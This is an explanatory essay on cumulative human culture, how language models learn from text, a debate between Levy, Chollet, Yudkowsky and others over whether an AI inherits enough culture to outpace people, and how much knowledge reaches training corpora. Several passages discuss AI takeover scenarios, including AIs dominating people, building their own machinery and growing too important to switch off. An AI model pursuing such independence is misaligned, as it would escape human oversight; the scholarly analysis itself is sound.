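# Language models as inheritors of human cumulative culture

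## Cumulative culture and how a language model learns from text

Cumulative culture is the knowledge, skills and tools that people have improved over generations until no one person could have invented them. It includes bows, boats, languages, laws, physics and medicine. A large language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to predict text from a very large amount of human writing. Both subjects are central to a debate about how powerful artificial intelligence (AI) can become. People owe much of their power to what earlier generations worked out, so some writers argue that an AI, however clever, would stay weak until it had built a culture of its own. Others reply that a model trained on human text starts with much of what civilization has already learned. Judging between these views requires understanding how culture accumulates and what happens when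 a model trains.

### How culture accumulates

In individual learning, also called asocial learning, an animal finds something out for itself by trial and error or by reasoning. In social learning, it learns from others by watching them, being taught by them or examining what they have made. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* points out that most real learning mixes the two, as when an apprentice copies a master and then corrects the result by trial and error. Many species learn socially, and many have traditions that differ from one group to the next, but traditions that keep improving are much rarer.

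In *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) compared the definitions in use and found four conditions common to all of them. Someone changes a behaviour or a tool, usually through individual learning. Others pick up the change through social learning. The change improves performance in some respect. Then the cycle repeats, producing further improvements. Meerkats don't meet the last condition. Their pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, but meerkats have not built on the tradition. In an experiment by Sasaki and Biro, by contrast, an experienced homing pigeon flew home with a naive partner, and the experimenters then kept replacing the more experienced bird with a new one. After five such "generations", the birds flew shorter routes than lone pigeons or unchanging pairs that had repeatedly made the same trip.

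Human culture has no fixed end point, unlike a pigeon's route, which can improve only until it is straight. People build on earlier techniques, develop rival designs, combine techniques and put them to new uses. New techniques also create new problems to solve, as the car did for makers of rubber tyres. Mesoudi and Thornton suspect that this open-endedness, more than simple accumulation, explains human success. But students must master earlier knowledge first, such as arithmetic before calculus, and mathematical models suggest that this growing burden of learning may slow further progress.

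The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared cumulative culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. Somebody invents a crude tool, a later user improves it, and others adopt the improved version, perhaps for many generations, until somebody improves it again. The ratchet slips if people copy an improvement badly, because the improvement soon disappears. In *Ratcheting up the ratchet*, Tennie, Call and Tomasello use this to distinguish human culture from that of chimpanzees, which mostly copy the product of a technique rather than the steps that lead to it. On their account, chimpanzee traditions stay within what the species could already do. It is still unclear how faithful the copying has to be. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes experiments in which rough copying was enough for improvement, at least with simple tools whose design shows how to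 make them.

Population size matters too. In an influential model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, each member of a new generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous one. Occasionally a lucky guess or error produces something better than the original. A large population produces enough of these improvements to make up for the losses from bad copying, but a small one may not. Henrich used the model to explain why the people of Tasmania lost complex tools after the sea cut them off from mainland Australia, though critics quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* doubt its assumptions and its fit with the evidence.

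The keel of the West Greenland kayak is a well-documented case of the ratchet. Inuit hunters used to paddle hard at their prey, pick up a harpoon and throw it straight over the bow. This failed with guns, because the kayak veered off course before the hunter could aim. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes how a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer began looking for a remedy in 1824. He first trailed a line behind the boat, which did not help. He then fastened a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern, in imitation of the rudders on European ships, but it was noisy and its fastenings kept failing. Younger hunters copied him anyway. They made the plate badly and, out of embarrassment, hid it below the waterline, where it turned out to hold the kayak steady enough for shooting. Fifty years of further small changes produced the modern keel.

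The mathematics of trial and error shows why nobody in that story had to be a genius. A small random change to a working design has about an even chance of improving it, whereas a large one nearly always makes it worse. Someone who had to invent the bow from nothing would use up a lifetime on a poor one, and their knowledge would die with them, but someone who starts from the best bow in the village can use that lifetime to improve it. Copiers can also combine designs. A hunter who takes the shape of the bow from the best local maker and the sinew lashing from the best hunter in a neighbouring community may end up with a better bow than any in the previous generation, without inventing anything.

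People can benefit from a practice without understanding why it works. Manioc, a starchy root, can release poisonous hydrogen cyanide unless cooks process it. Processing removes the bitter taste before it makes the root safe, and the symptoms of poisoning appear long after the meal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats this example from Henrich, who finds it hard to see how any single insightful person could have worked out the full procedure.

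Boyd and colleagues use evolutionary models to show that the ease of copying compared with discovery cannot fully explain why culture helps. While copiers are few, they do well because they get useful behaviour without the effort of discovering it, so copying spreads. More people then copy other copiers, and the chain back to someone who actually examined the world grows longer. Because the world changes in the meantime, some of what they copy is out of date. Copying keeps spreading until this disadvantage cancels the benefit of the saved effort, at which point the population is no better adapted than one in which nobody copies. Social learning makes people better adapted on average only if it also makes the population better at producing useful knowledge, for example by letting people build on small improvements, or by letting them learn for themselves when that is easy and from others when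 it is hard.

The same paper cites stranded explorers as evidence that individual intelligence is not enough. Sir John Franklin's expedition became trapped in the ice at King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in 1846. It had a carefully chosen crew, three years' food and an extensive library, and every man died. The island was rich in game, and the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and brought his crew through alive. Lead from their tinned food may have weakened Franklin's men, which complicates the comparison, but in two years these capable men did not work out what the Netsilik knew.

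Scholars disagree about how much of human success to credit to culture and how much to individual intelligence, though both sides accept that people reason and learn from each other. Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, addresses Alfred Russel Wallace's puzzle of why humans have abstract intelligence when it seemed to be of no use to early humans. Pinker answers that people used reasoning to overcome the defences of plants and animals, for instance with weapons and traps, and that intelligence evolved for a life that depended on knowledge and on other people. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich reply that no individual is nearly clever enough to live in even one habitat without inherited knowledge.

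### How a language model learns

Developers begin with a training corpus, a collection of text and other data from encyclopedias, academic articles, books, websites and computer code. Software splits the text into tokens, usually words or parts of words, which the model reads and predicts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which OpenAI's GPT-4 handles as three tokens: "met", "aph" and "ysics". Meta trained the largest version of Llama 2, released in 2023, on 2 trillion tokens.

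The model is a long series of arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters, which are numbers used in those operations. Llama 2 had 70 billion of them. Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer. Roughly, a transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and training gives tokens with similar meanings similar vectors. Successive layers of calculation then add information from the context. In self-attention, the model scores each earlier token for relevance to the current one. This lets it add information from a noun to the vector for a later "it" that refers to that noun. Finally, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

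Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text from the corpus and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the token that might come next. The text itself contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. The usual measure of error is the loss:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

T is the number of tokens in the text, x_t is the token at position t, and x_<t is all the tokens before it. p(x_t | x_<t) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all T positions. If the model was certain of the correct token, the loss for that token is 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a token given one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6. The loss for the whole text is the average over its tokens.

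The weights start random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. After each batch of text, the training program calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this until the model predicts well across the whole range of the corpus.

A model trained only to predict text still learns facts, because some words are very hard to predict without them. Take the sentence "Unprocessed manioc can release hydrogen cyanide", and assume for simplicity that "cyanide" is a single token in a vocabulary of 50,000 (the probabilities that follow are only illustrations). An untrained model gives "cyanide" a probability of about one in 50,000, which is a loss of 10.8 (the negative natural log of the probability). Once the weights reflect which words tend to follow "hydrogen", the likely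 candidates are "peroxide", "gas", "bonds", "cyanide" and a few others. The probability might now be one in fifty and the loss 3.9. Grammar and common phrases can't improve the prediction much further, since "hydrogen peroxide" would make an equally good English sentence. To reduce the loss to 0.1, which takes a probability of 90 percent, the weights must in some way store the fact that connects manioc with cyanide.

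A model could also lower its loss by memorizing this one sentence, and models do memorize some of their text. But people write about manioc in many different ways, describing how to soak the root, poisonings in a famine, and the chemistry of the plant. Storing a link between manioc and cyanide lowers the loss on all of these passages, while memorizing one sentence helps with only that sentence. A single sentence among trillions of tokens hardly changes the average loss, so training puts much less pressure on a model to store a fact that the corpus mentions once than one that it repeats in many forms. Training also rewards a model for matching what people wrote, whether or not they were right. If most of the corpus said that raw manioc was harmless, a model would lower its loss by predicting that.

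Pretraining produces a model that continues text fluently and has, as Millière and Buckner put it, "no intrinsic preference for truthful, useful, or inoffensive language". Developers then fine-tune it, training the same weights further towards a different objective. In one popular method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several of the model's responses by how helpful, honest and harmless they are. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a separate program that gives any response a numerical score. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

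In reinforcement learning, a model tries things, and a score of the result determines how its weights change. The score can come from human opinion or from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. In some fields, this kind of training has taken AI systems beyond anything in the human record.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, but the model can still adapt to the text a user gives it. Given a few English sentences with French translations and then one more English sentence, it will translate the last one. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it does not change the weights.

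In terms of cultural evolution, pretraining looks like social learning on a huge scale, and reinforcement learning against an automatic check looks more like individual learning. The comparison is loose, since a model in pretraining has only what somebody recorded, whereas an apprentice can watch a bowyer work and ask questions.

### Three forms in which people hold culture

How much that difference matters depends on where the culture is stored. Some of it is in written statements, such as facts, instructions, arguments and designs. Some is tacit knowledge, the skill or judgement that people have not put into words or cannot. The rest is in physical things, such as tools, buildings and machines, and in the organizations that run them. A kayak draws on all three. Somebody could write down its dimensions, but the builder has to judge by feel how tight a seam should be, and nobody can hunt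 from the kayak until someone has built it from driftwood and skins.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland lost important tools and the skills to make them in the 1820s. An epidemic apparently killed the older, knowledgeable members of the group, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. According to Boyd and colleagues, the survivors remembered that kayaks, bows and fishing spears existed but could not make them. For about forty years they could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the fish that filled their streams. Their numbers fell. Around 1862 a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their population grew again.

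The Polar Inuit had kept only a bare memory, far less than a good manual would contain. Nobody had written such a manual, so the episode does not show whether a full description would have been enough. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich estimate in *The cultural evolution of technology* that an Inuit instruction manual for technology would run to hundreds of pages, and that a competent Inuit would need further volumes of similar length on natural history, social rules, language and beliefs. A language model could learn from such a library if it existed, but in pretraining it learns about skills and machines only to the extent that somebody has described, photographed or recorded them.

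## The argument that an AI would need its own culture, and the reply

Writers on AI have used the evidence about stranded explorers and Inuit tools to question the well-known prediction of an intelligence explosion, or singularity. According to this prediction, people will one day build a machine more intelligent than themselves. That machine should be able to design a better one, and so on, until machines are far more intelligent than any person. Many who expect this also expect such machines to be so powerful that people's future would depend on the machines' goals.

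The own-culture argument against this prediction has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People owe their power over the world more to cumulative culture than to individual intelligence.
2. A new AI would have intelligence but no culture.
3. Building a culture takes many minds and a long time.
4. Therefore, intelligence alone would not let a new AI dominate people.

Several writers in the debate supply parts of this argument, but nobody sets it out in quite this form. They also disagree about how intelligent a machine could become.

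### Levy on the limits of intelligence

The philosopher Neil Levy gives the fullest version of the argument in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016). He thinks it reasonable to expect machines much more intelligent than people this century, but he doubts that they would soon control our fate as we now control the fate of gorillas.

Levy thinks most people assume otherwise because they hold what he calls the Martian model, after the film *The Martian*, whose stranded hero survives by reasoning through one problem after another. On this model, humans spread across the planet because they were clever, so a cleverer machine would do even better. Levy thinks the model is false. He estimates that the problem-solving ability people have from their brains alone is not much more impressive than a gorilla's, and he cites failed Arctic and Australian expeditions to show how little it achieves without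 local knowledge. He also notes that our species appeared about 200,000 years ago and has probably not become much more intelligent since, yet its ability to solve problems has grown greatly in the last 50,000 years.

Levy also describes an experiment in which adults used a rake, teeth down, to pull in out-of-reach sweets. Many sweets slipped between the teeth. When chimpanzees got the rake, they turned it over and used the flat side, which worked much better. Children tended to copy the bad technique. Although the chimpanzees behaved more intelligently, Levy infers that copying local ways of doing things must have served humans better than working things out.

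Levy acknowledges that none of this shows a machine would need culture. People outcompete birds without learning to fly, and machines might outcompete people without doing what made people successful. Culture partly makes up for weaknesses in individual minds, and Levy considers the possibility that a machine could lack those weaknesses. For example, people look for evidence that supports their own views and overlook evidence against them. This does less damage in science because rivals attack each other's theories. A machine that searched for evidence on both sides from the start might not need rivals.

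Levy gives two answers. First, greater speed does not remove the need for mental shortcuts, because almost anything could be relevant to a question. Even choosing a restaurant could involve the price, the weather, the distance to the next destination, and endless other considerations, so any mind needs some rule for when to stop. Second, bias may be useful in a group, since people who argue hard for their own views may explore the possibilities more thoroughly than dispassionate people would. These answers suggest that a machine might benefit from working with others, but they don't show that a very fast machine working alone would be weak. Levy allows in his conclusion that a superintelligent machine might manage without culture. He claims to have undermined the intuition that intelligence would make machines powerful, because we should hesitate to assume this if intelligence is not what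 made people powerful.

### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the deep learning software Keras, made a related argument in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long warned of the dangers of superintelligent AI, quoted and answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

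Levy accepts that machines could become vastly more intelligent than people. Chollet denies that a mind's intelligence can grow much independently of its surroundings. He regards a brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. A clever person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. Chollet writes, "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape." He concludes that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in today's world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does now. If a better brain were enough to achieve more, he argues, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have exceptional power over their circumstances, and they mostly don't.

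He applies the same reasoning to the design of AI. Human intelligence, he says, lies mostly outside our brains, in books, computers, mathematics, science and the internet. Billions of people built these over thousands of years, and civilization as a whole may use them to create a superhuman AI. But that AI could not create a better one by itself, just as no single person could.

A post from the Foresight Institute, a technology research organization, draws a similar conclusion on the grounds that no person or machine has ever done a significant share of civilization's thinking. Even Thomas Edison's biggest invention, according to the post, was the research laboratory, where he put hundreds of people to work. The first machine able to think like a person would therefore add one person's effort to AI research, and such machines would speed it up significantly only once they were as numerous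 as the researchers. This argument is good for the first machine but weaker for what happens next, because software is easy to copy, and with enough computers there could soon be thousands of such machines.

Yudkowsky replies that differences between people are a poor guide to what machines could do. Albert Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. Yudkowsky also asks why Chollet's reasoning wouldn't equally show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. That question has less force against Levy, who can answer that culture accounts for most of the difference. *Limits to Learning*, an essay written after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, calls the difference in individual intelligence between the two species "small to none". Even on that view, human brains differ in a crucial way, because people are much readier to imitate,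 and this made cumulative culture possible.

A mathematical result also divides Chollet and Yudkowsky. The "no free lunch" theorem shows that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. Chollet takes this to mean that there is no such thing as general intelligence, only intelligence suited to particular problems. Yudkowsky answers that most possible problems have no pattern to find, whereas the real world is full of patterns. He uses a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives this probability that the next toss will be heads:

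P(heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any tosses, the probability of heads is one half. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it is 151/227, or about two thirds. The rule works for a coin with any bias, without the bias being specified in advance, but it would miss a pattern such as strictly alternating heads and tails. A person can learn both the bias and the alternation, and is in that sense more general. Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience before it can solve a particular problem, but he objects that Chollet has not shown that a mind needs much experience, or that getting it would take years instead of days.

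Boaz (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains why some individuals changed history. But he argues that if ordinary people have collectively come this far in 200,000 years, simulating a larger population of them at higher speed would make discovery faster. He also disputes Chollet's claim that science advances linearly, because scientists use discoveries to make further discoveries. Quantum physics, for example, helps engineers build computers that then help physicists. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent science has progressed linearly, which he blames partly on bureaucracy, but he considers the exponential growth of the world economy a clear counterexample to the idea that self-reinforcing processes never grow exponentially in practice.

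### The inheritance reply

The inheritance reply denies the second premise, that a new AI would have no culture. A model trained on human text does not have to spend thousands of years rediscovering what people already know. This reply is compatible with the claim that culture made people powerful. The more people owe their power to culture, the more an AI gains by acquiring it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a version of this idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to argue that an AI might improve very quickly after reaching human level. He described the speed of improvement with a simple ratio:

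rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, lists several sources of improvement, including "content", the material from which an AI could learn. Its recalcitrance might be very low because civilization has already produced so much of it. An AI that understood text as well as a person but read far faster could quickly read the whole internet and become much more capable. One member of the group called such a store of unused material a "content overhang".

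Another member asked why an AI would reach human level without having read most of the internet on the way. Developers use easy improvements as they find them, so the AI would probably have already learned from that content, which could give it a boost only once in any case. Language models have developed much as this objection suggests, since their abilities come from training on vast amounts of text. This weakens Bostrom's case for a sudden jump after human level, but not the inheritance reply, which requires only that an AI have civilization's knowledge, even if it acquires it gradually.

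Yudkowsky uses the game of Go to make the same kind of reply to Chollet. Human masters learn from records of old games and from stronger players. Even the most talented person could not expect to beat a professional of the lowest rank if they had to work out the whole art alone. AlphaGo, the AI company DeepMind's Go program, didn't need human teachers in this way, because it started from a large store of recorded human games. (A later version, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed human players without using any human games.) Yudkowsky sees no reason why general reasoning could not be passed on in a similar way. He replies "It can't eat the Internet?" to Chollet's claim that a superhuman AI in the modern world would achieve no more than a smart person.

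The Go example is convincing for Go, because a game record contains every move. Records of most human activities are much less complete. A kayak-building manual leaves out much of what the builder did, and a report of a laboratory experiment rarely describes every failed attempt. How well the example extends to the rest of culture therefore depends on how much of that culture people have recorded.

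Yudkowsky also replies to the claim that building a culture takes many minds and a long time. Chollet observes that as knowledge grows, scientists spend longer in education and work in narrower fields. Yudkowsky attributes this to human brains, which can't hold everything and start from nothing at each birth. Computers can copy what they have learned. He adds that human groups combine their abilities inefficiently, citing a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. The game shows that one mind can beat a large group, but it is weak evidence on whether that mind could do without culture, since Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players.

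Chollet also cites feral children, who grow up without human company and, he says, can no longer learn language when they return to civilization. Yudkowsky replies that the brain's visual cortex also develops poorly without visual input, but this doesn't mean that light contains the instructions for seeing. Human brains evolved with light and other people always present, so they never had to be able to develop without either. Feral children therefore show that human brains depend on company, but not how much of a person's intelligence comes from culture or how much culture an AI would have to absorb.

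### Levy's conditions

Levy foresaw the inheritance reply in 2016. He grants that AIs might learn the techniques and know-how in our culture from books, academic journals, newspapers and novels, which people have already digitized. He also grants that an AI that was more intelligent than us and made about as much use of our culture as we do would have greater intellectual powers than ours. But he thinks this would follow only under two conditions.

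One condition for a library of human knowledge to be enough for an AI is that the world stands still. Levy bases this condition on work by Richerson and Boyd, who found that evolution favours imitation when the environment changes, but not too fast. If nothing changes, genes can come to hold the solutions, and if everything changes quickly, what worked for one's parents no longer works. In between, people do well by copying what others know and continuing to add to it. An AI that had only the library would lack whatever the culture learned after the library was made. The library would be enough only if AIs could slow the world's changes drastically. Levy thinks this very unlikely, because the world is changing faster than ever, the arrival of AI would probably speed up the change, and AIs able to halt it would already need to have the power that a static world was supposed to give them.

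This is a good reason to think that an AI could not rely on one snapshot forever, but a weaker reason to think that the snapshot would be of little use. Most of the chemistry in a ten-year-old textbook still works, so an AI that had learned from it would be behind only on what had changed since. It could also read new publications. In another endnote, Levy imagines AIs that are more intelligent than people and keep up with all our cultural innovations. He does not think they would threaten us, because they would need people to keep producing the innovations. Here he is arguing that the AIs would depend on our culture, not that they would lack culture.

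The other condition, also in an endnote, is that people can state all of a culture's practical knowledge as facts without losing much. Otherwise, a digitized library would lack something important in the culture. Philosophers distinguish knowing facts, such as that manioc can be poisonous, from knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle. Levy notes that the philosopher Jason Stanley argues that knowing how is reducible to knowing facts, but Levy himself argues that it isn't. He adds that AIs with suitable bodies might acquire practical knowledge anyway.

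Whether Stanley or Levy is right about the philosophical question, what a model can learn in practice depends on which skills people have described or recorded, and how well. A model can't learn a skill from text unless somebody has described it, even if Stanley is right. If Levy is right, it might still pick up a useful part of the skill from videos or from many partial descriptions.

### AIs with their own culture

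Levy thinks AIs could have a culture of their own. "Culture is no more mysterious than intelligence," he writes, and a machine that can have intelligence can also have culture. AIs might improve on the way human culture develops by adjusting the tendencies that lead people to adopt some innovations and reject others, or by simulating many versions of a culture and keeping the ones that solved problems best. Levy therefore argues that an AI would need a culture before it became powerful, but he sets no permanent limit on its power.

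Levy remains optimistic because he thinks AIs may benefit from human diversity. Groups whose members think alike tend to drift towards extreme versions of what they already believed, while groups with varied views examine more possibilities. AIs could try to simulate such variety, but Levy suggests that it may be more efficient to draw on the variety among people. AIs would then have a reason to let people live well enough to keep investigating questions that interest the AIs. People would also benefit from the AIs' inventions, since innovations have often spread even between hostile groups, and this might keep people from falling too far behind.

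Levy admits that AIs might simulate diversity well enough to do without people, or that their innovations might do people more harm than good. The argument has another gap. Even if human diversity is useful to AIs, they would have reason to protect it only if it were worth more to them than whatever else they could do with the land, energy and materials that people use.

*Limits to Learning* accepts much of the reply that language models inherit human culture, but still reaches a version of the conclusion that an AI would need its own. It compares pretraining to the way people learn by imitation. Once people have learned everything they can from others, they have to try new things, and most new things fail. The paper argues that the same would be true of a model that had absorbed everything in human culture. The author thinks knowledge matters more than raw intelligence, and asks whether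 the reader would rather have every research paper of the next fifty years today or an IQ of 200, or even 400. A larger model can learn more from the same data, but with diminishing returns. The author thinks the danger is less likely to come from a single brilliant AI than from large groups of AI agents that run part of the economy, develop a culture separate from ours and become too important to switch off.

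This changes the own-culture argument considerably. The claim is no longer that a new AI starts with nothing. It is that an AI starts roughly where civilization is and then needs time, and many trials, to get much further. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, offers some mathematics that helps to explain why going further might be slow. He begins with Bostrom's ratio and writes I for intelligence, t for time and R for recalcitrance. If the system puts some of its own intelligence into improving itself, while people also contribute a fixed amount of effort, the ratio becomes:

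dI/dt = (αI + β) / R

Here, α is the effort the system contributes per unit of its intelligence, and β is the effort people contribute. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, because each gain increases the effort that goes into the next. But R might also rise, for example because the easy improvements come first. If it rises linearly with intelligence, so that R = cI + d, the growth rate approaches α/c as I becomes large, and intelligence grows steadily instead of exploding.

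To judge whether R would rise, Benthall considers prediction, which is useful for almost any goal. A system that draws conclusions from evidence could predict better in four ways. It could calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect. It could calculate faster, up to the limits of its hardware. It could start with better assumptions, but it can't choose them intelligently before it has evidence. Or it could get better data, to which he sees no fixed limit. But a system can't collect data by thinking alone, because it has to interact with the world. The formula does not show how fast R rises in practice, and Benthall says his argument is not decisive. A system could also improve a great deal before reaching any of these limits. If he is right about data, though, the training corpus is valuable because it records what people learned about the world through thousands of years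 of effort. An AI gets that record with little effort, but somebody or something still has to collect new observations.

### Questions the reply has to answer

The inheritance reply clearly refutes the claim that a new AI would have to start from nothing. How much more it shows depends on the answers to six questions about what a model inherits and what it can do with it.

- Capture: how much of what people know has anyone written down or recorded, and how much of that reaches a training corpus? Levy's doubts about practical knowledge belong here.
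- Retention: how much of the corpus does a model keep in its weights, especially of facts that appear only once?
- Use: can a model apply what it has stored to a new problem? One member of the *Superintelligence* reading group objected that reading gives only theoretical knowledge, and that people learn to use it through practice and setbacks.
- Physical embodiment: how much of civilization's power lies in machines, institutions and supply chains that an AI cannot acquire by reading? Yudkowsky suggests that an AI able to design proteins for any purpose could build its own biological machinery and do without most of the human economy. Chollet expects the rest of civilization to remain a limit on what any software can do.
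- Going further: can a model that learned from human work do better than the people who produced it, and how much new trial and error would that take?
- Renewal: once the world has moved on from the training corpus, can AIs update their knowledge themselves, or do they still need people to produce more of it?

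## How much human knowledge reaches the training data

Before a model can learn something in pretraining, somebody has to put it into words or record it, and a copy has to survive. Somebody then has to digitize the copy, and the AI developer has to obtain the file and choose it for the training corpus. Some knowledge is lost at every stage. Researchers have made reasonable estimates of the losses for books and web pages, but estimates for archives, company records and spoken knowledge are rough or missing.

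### Books and archives

In August 2010 Google, which was scanning large libraries' collections, announced that the world had 129,864,880 books, as Weintraub (2010) reported in *Google counts 130 million products to sell (books)*. Google counted hardback and paperback editions separately, as well as the many editions of *Hamlet*, so the number of different works is smaller. According to Computerworld, it had scanned 12 million books by June of that year, or about 9 percent, and planned to scan the rest within a decade. HathiTrust, a digital library shared by research libraries, lists 17.6 million digitized volumes. These contain only about 8.5 million book titles because a long work or a journal can fill many volumes.

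Developers can train a model on a scanned book only if they can get the file. HathiTrust lists only about 40 percent of its volumes as public domain, meaning copyright no longer restricts them. Contracts can limit access to these too. According to Penn Libraries, an agreement with Google raised the number of HathiTrust items its researchers could analyse as text from about 800,000 to 6.6 million.

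Harvard's library shows several of these losses. Google began scanning it in 2006, and Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, describe how they turned the scans into training data. Google's system listed 1,075,899 volumes, but the team could download only 1,004,977. They suspect that Google never scanned at least some of the rest. They released the 983,004 volumes that they had identified as public domain, which contain about 242 billion tokens. Meta used 15 trillion tokens to train Llama 3 in 2024, according to a later version of Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), *Will we run out of data?*, so the released volumes would have made up less than 2 percent of that corpus.

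Copyright also limits such a collection to mostly old books. About a third of Harvard's volumes have no usable date, but 89 percent of the rest date from 1820 to 1920. A model trained only on these books would learn a lot about law, literature and nineteenth-century science, but almost nothing about antibiotics or computers.

Harvard's volumes average about 230,000 tokens. If the 130 million books that Google estimates exist worldwide were equally long, they would contain about 30 trillion tokens, twice as many as the Llama 3 corpus. This estimate is rough, because it counts each edition of a book separately and Harvard's books may not be typical. Still, it suggests that a large model could train on all the world's books if they were scanned and permission were granted.

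Archival records are less likely than published books to reach the training data. A book usually exists in many copies, any of which can be scanned, while a letter, a ship's log or a court file often exists only once, in handwriting that software reads badly. Nobody has a good worldwide figure for how much of this material is online. Museums hold hundreds of thousands of clay tablets from ancient Mesopotamia, for example, and specialists have published only a minority of them. Most of their contents cannot reach a corpus until somebody reads and transcribes them. Many of the tablets are receipts and lists, so their absence matters more for history than for engineering.

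### The web and what developers discard

Most open training datasets start from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages. To find out how much text the web holds in total, Villalobos and colleagues multiplied the number of pages in Google's index by the average length of a page and the number of tokens per byte. They put the index at about 250 billion pages, the plain text of a page at 7,000 bytes, and a token at 4 bytes:

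250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Allowing for uncertainty in each of these numbers, they estimated that the indexed web held a median of 510 trillion tokens in 2024, with a 95 percent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They estimated that Common Crawl had 130 trillion. Llama 3's dataset of 15 trillion tokens, one of the largest disclosed at the time, would be about 3 percent of the median for the indexed web.

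Developers discard much of the web on purpose, because it is full of menus, advertisements, spam and copies of other pages. Deduplication software compares documents and removes those that are identical or nearly so. This loses little knowledge, although it reduces how often the corpus repeats a fact, which affects whether a model retains it. Quality filters remove much more. Some apply simple rules, such as rejecting pages with too few complete sentences. Others use a smaller language model to score each passage by its perplexity, which comes from the loss L described earlier:

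perplexity = e^L

A passage with an average loss of 3 has a perplexity of about 20. The model was roughly as uncertain at each token as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment in which Marion and colleagues used ordinary filters to reduce part of Common Crawl to 20 percent of its size, then used perplexity to remove half of what remained. Models trained on this final tenth performed best, with no apparent benefit from using the rest. Penedo and colleagues removed only about 30 percent through filtering, and their web dataset also outperformed hand-picked collections. From these results, Villalobos and colleagues conclude that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. For Common Crawl, that would be at most 52 trillion tokens.

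These experiments judged text by its effect on a model's general performance, which is a poor measure of what the discarded pages contained. A page in an unusual dialect or about an obscure craft may get a high perplexity because the scoring model has seen few pages like it. A filter that rejects high-perplexity text will therefore remove some of the rarest knowledge along with the spam.

Developers also filter some languages more strictly than others. *Apertus* (2025) describes how the developers of a Swiss open model used FineWeb-2, a cleaned collection of web pages in languages other than English. For 20 languages with plenty of text, including Russian, German and Vietnamese, they kept only the best 10 or 33 percent of documents. For all the others, they chose documents at random. This protects small languages from a strict filter, but the model then learns from whatever happened to be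 online in those languages.

In some languages, governments produce a lot of the text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supplied 17.8 percent of the FineWeb-2 pages in Uyghur, 8.3 percent in Turkmen and 6.8 percent in Khmer, but only 1 percent in Russian and 0.2 percent in Chinese. Russia and China have plenty of state media, but there is far more other text in Russian and Chinese. A model may therefore learn more of the official view of events in a small language than in a large one.

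### Whose text it is

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of the world's speakers. The last column below shows the first share divided by the second.

| Language | Share of pages (%) | Share of speakers (%) | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
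| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

English has the most text by far, but German and Japanese have more text per speaker. Japanese has about twenty times as many pages per speaker as Arabic. FineWeb-2 is similarly uneven, with about 63 million documents in Czech, which has roughly ten million speakers, but only 21 million in Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers.

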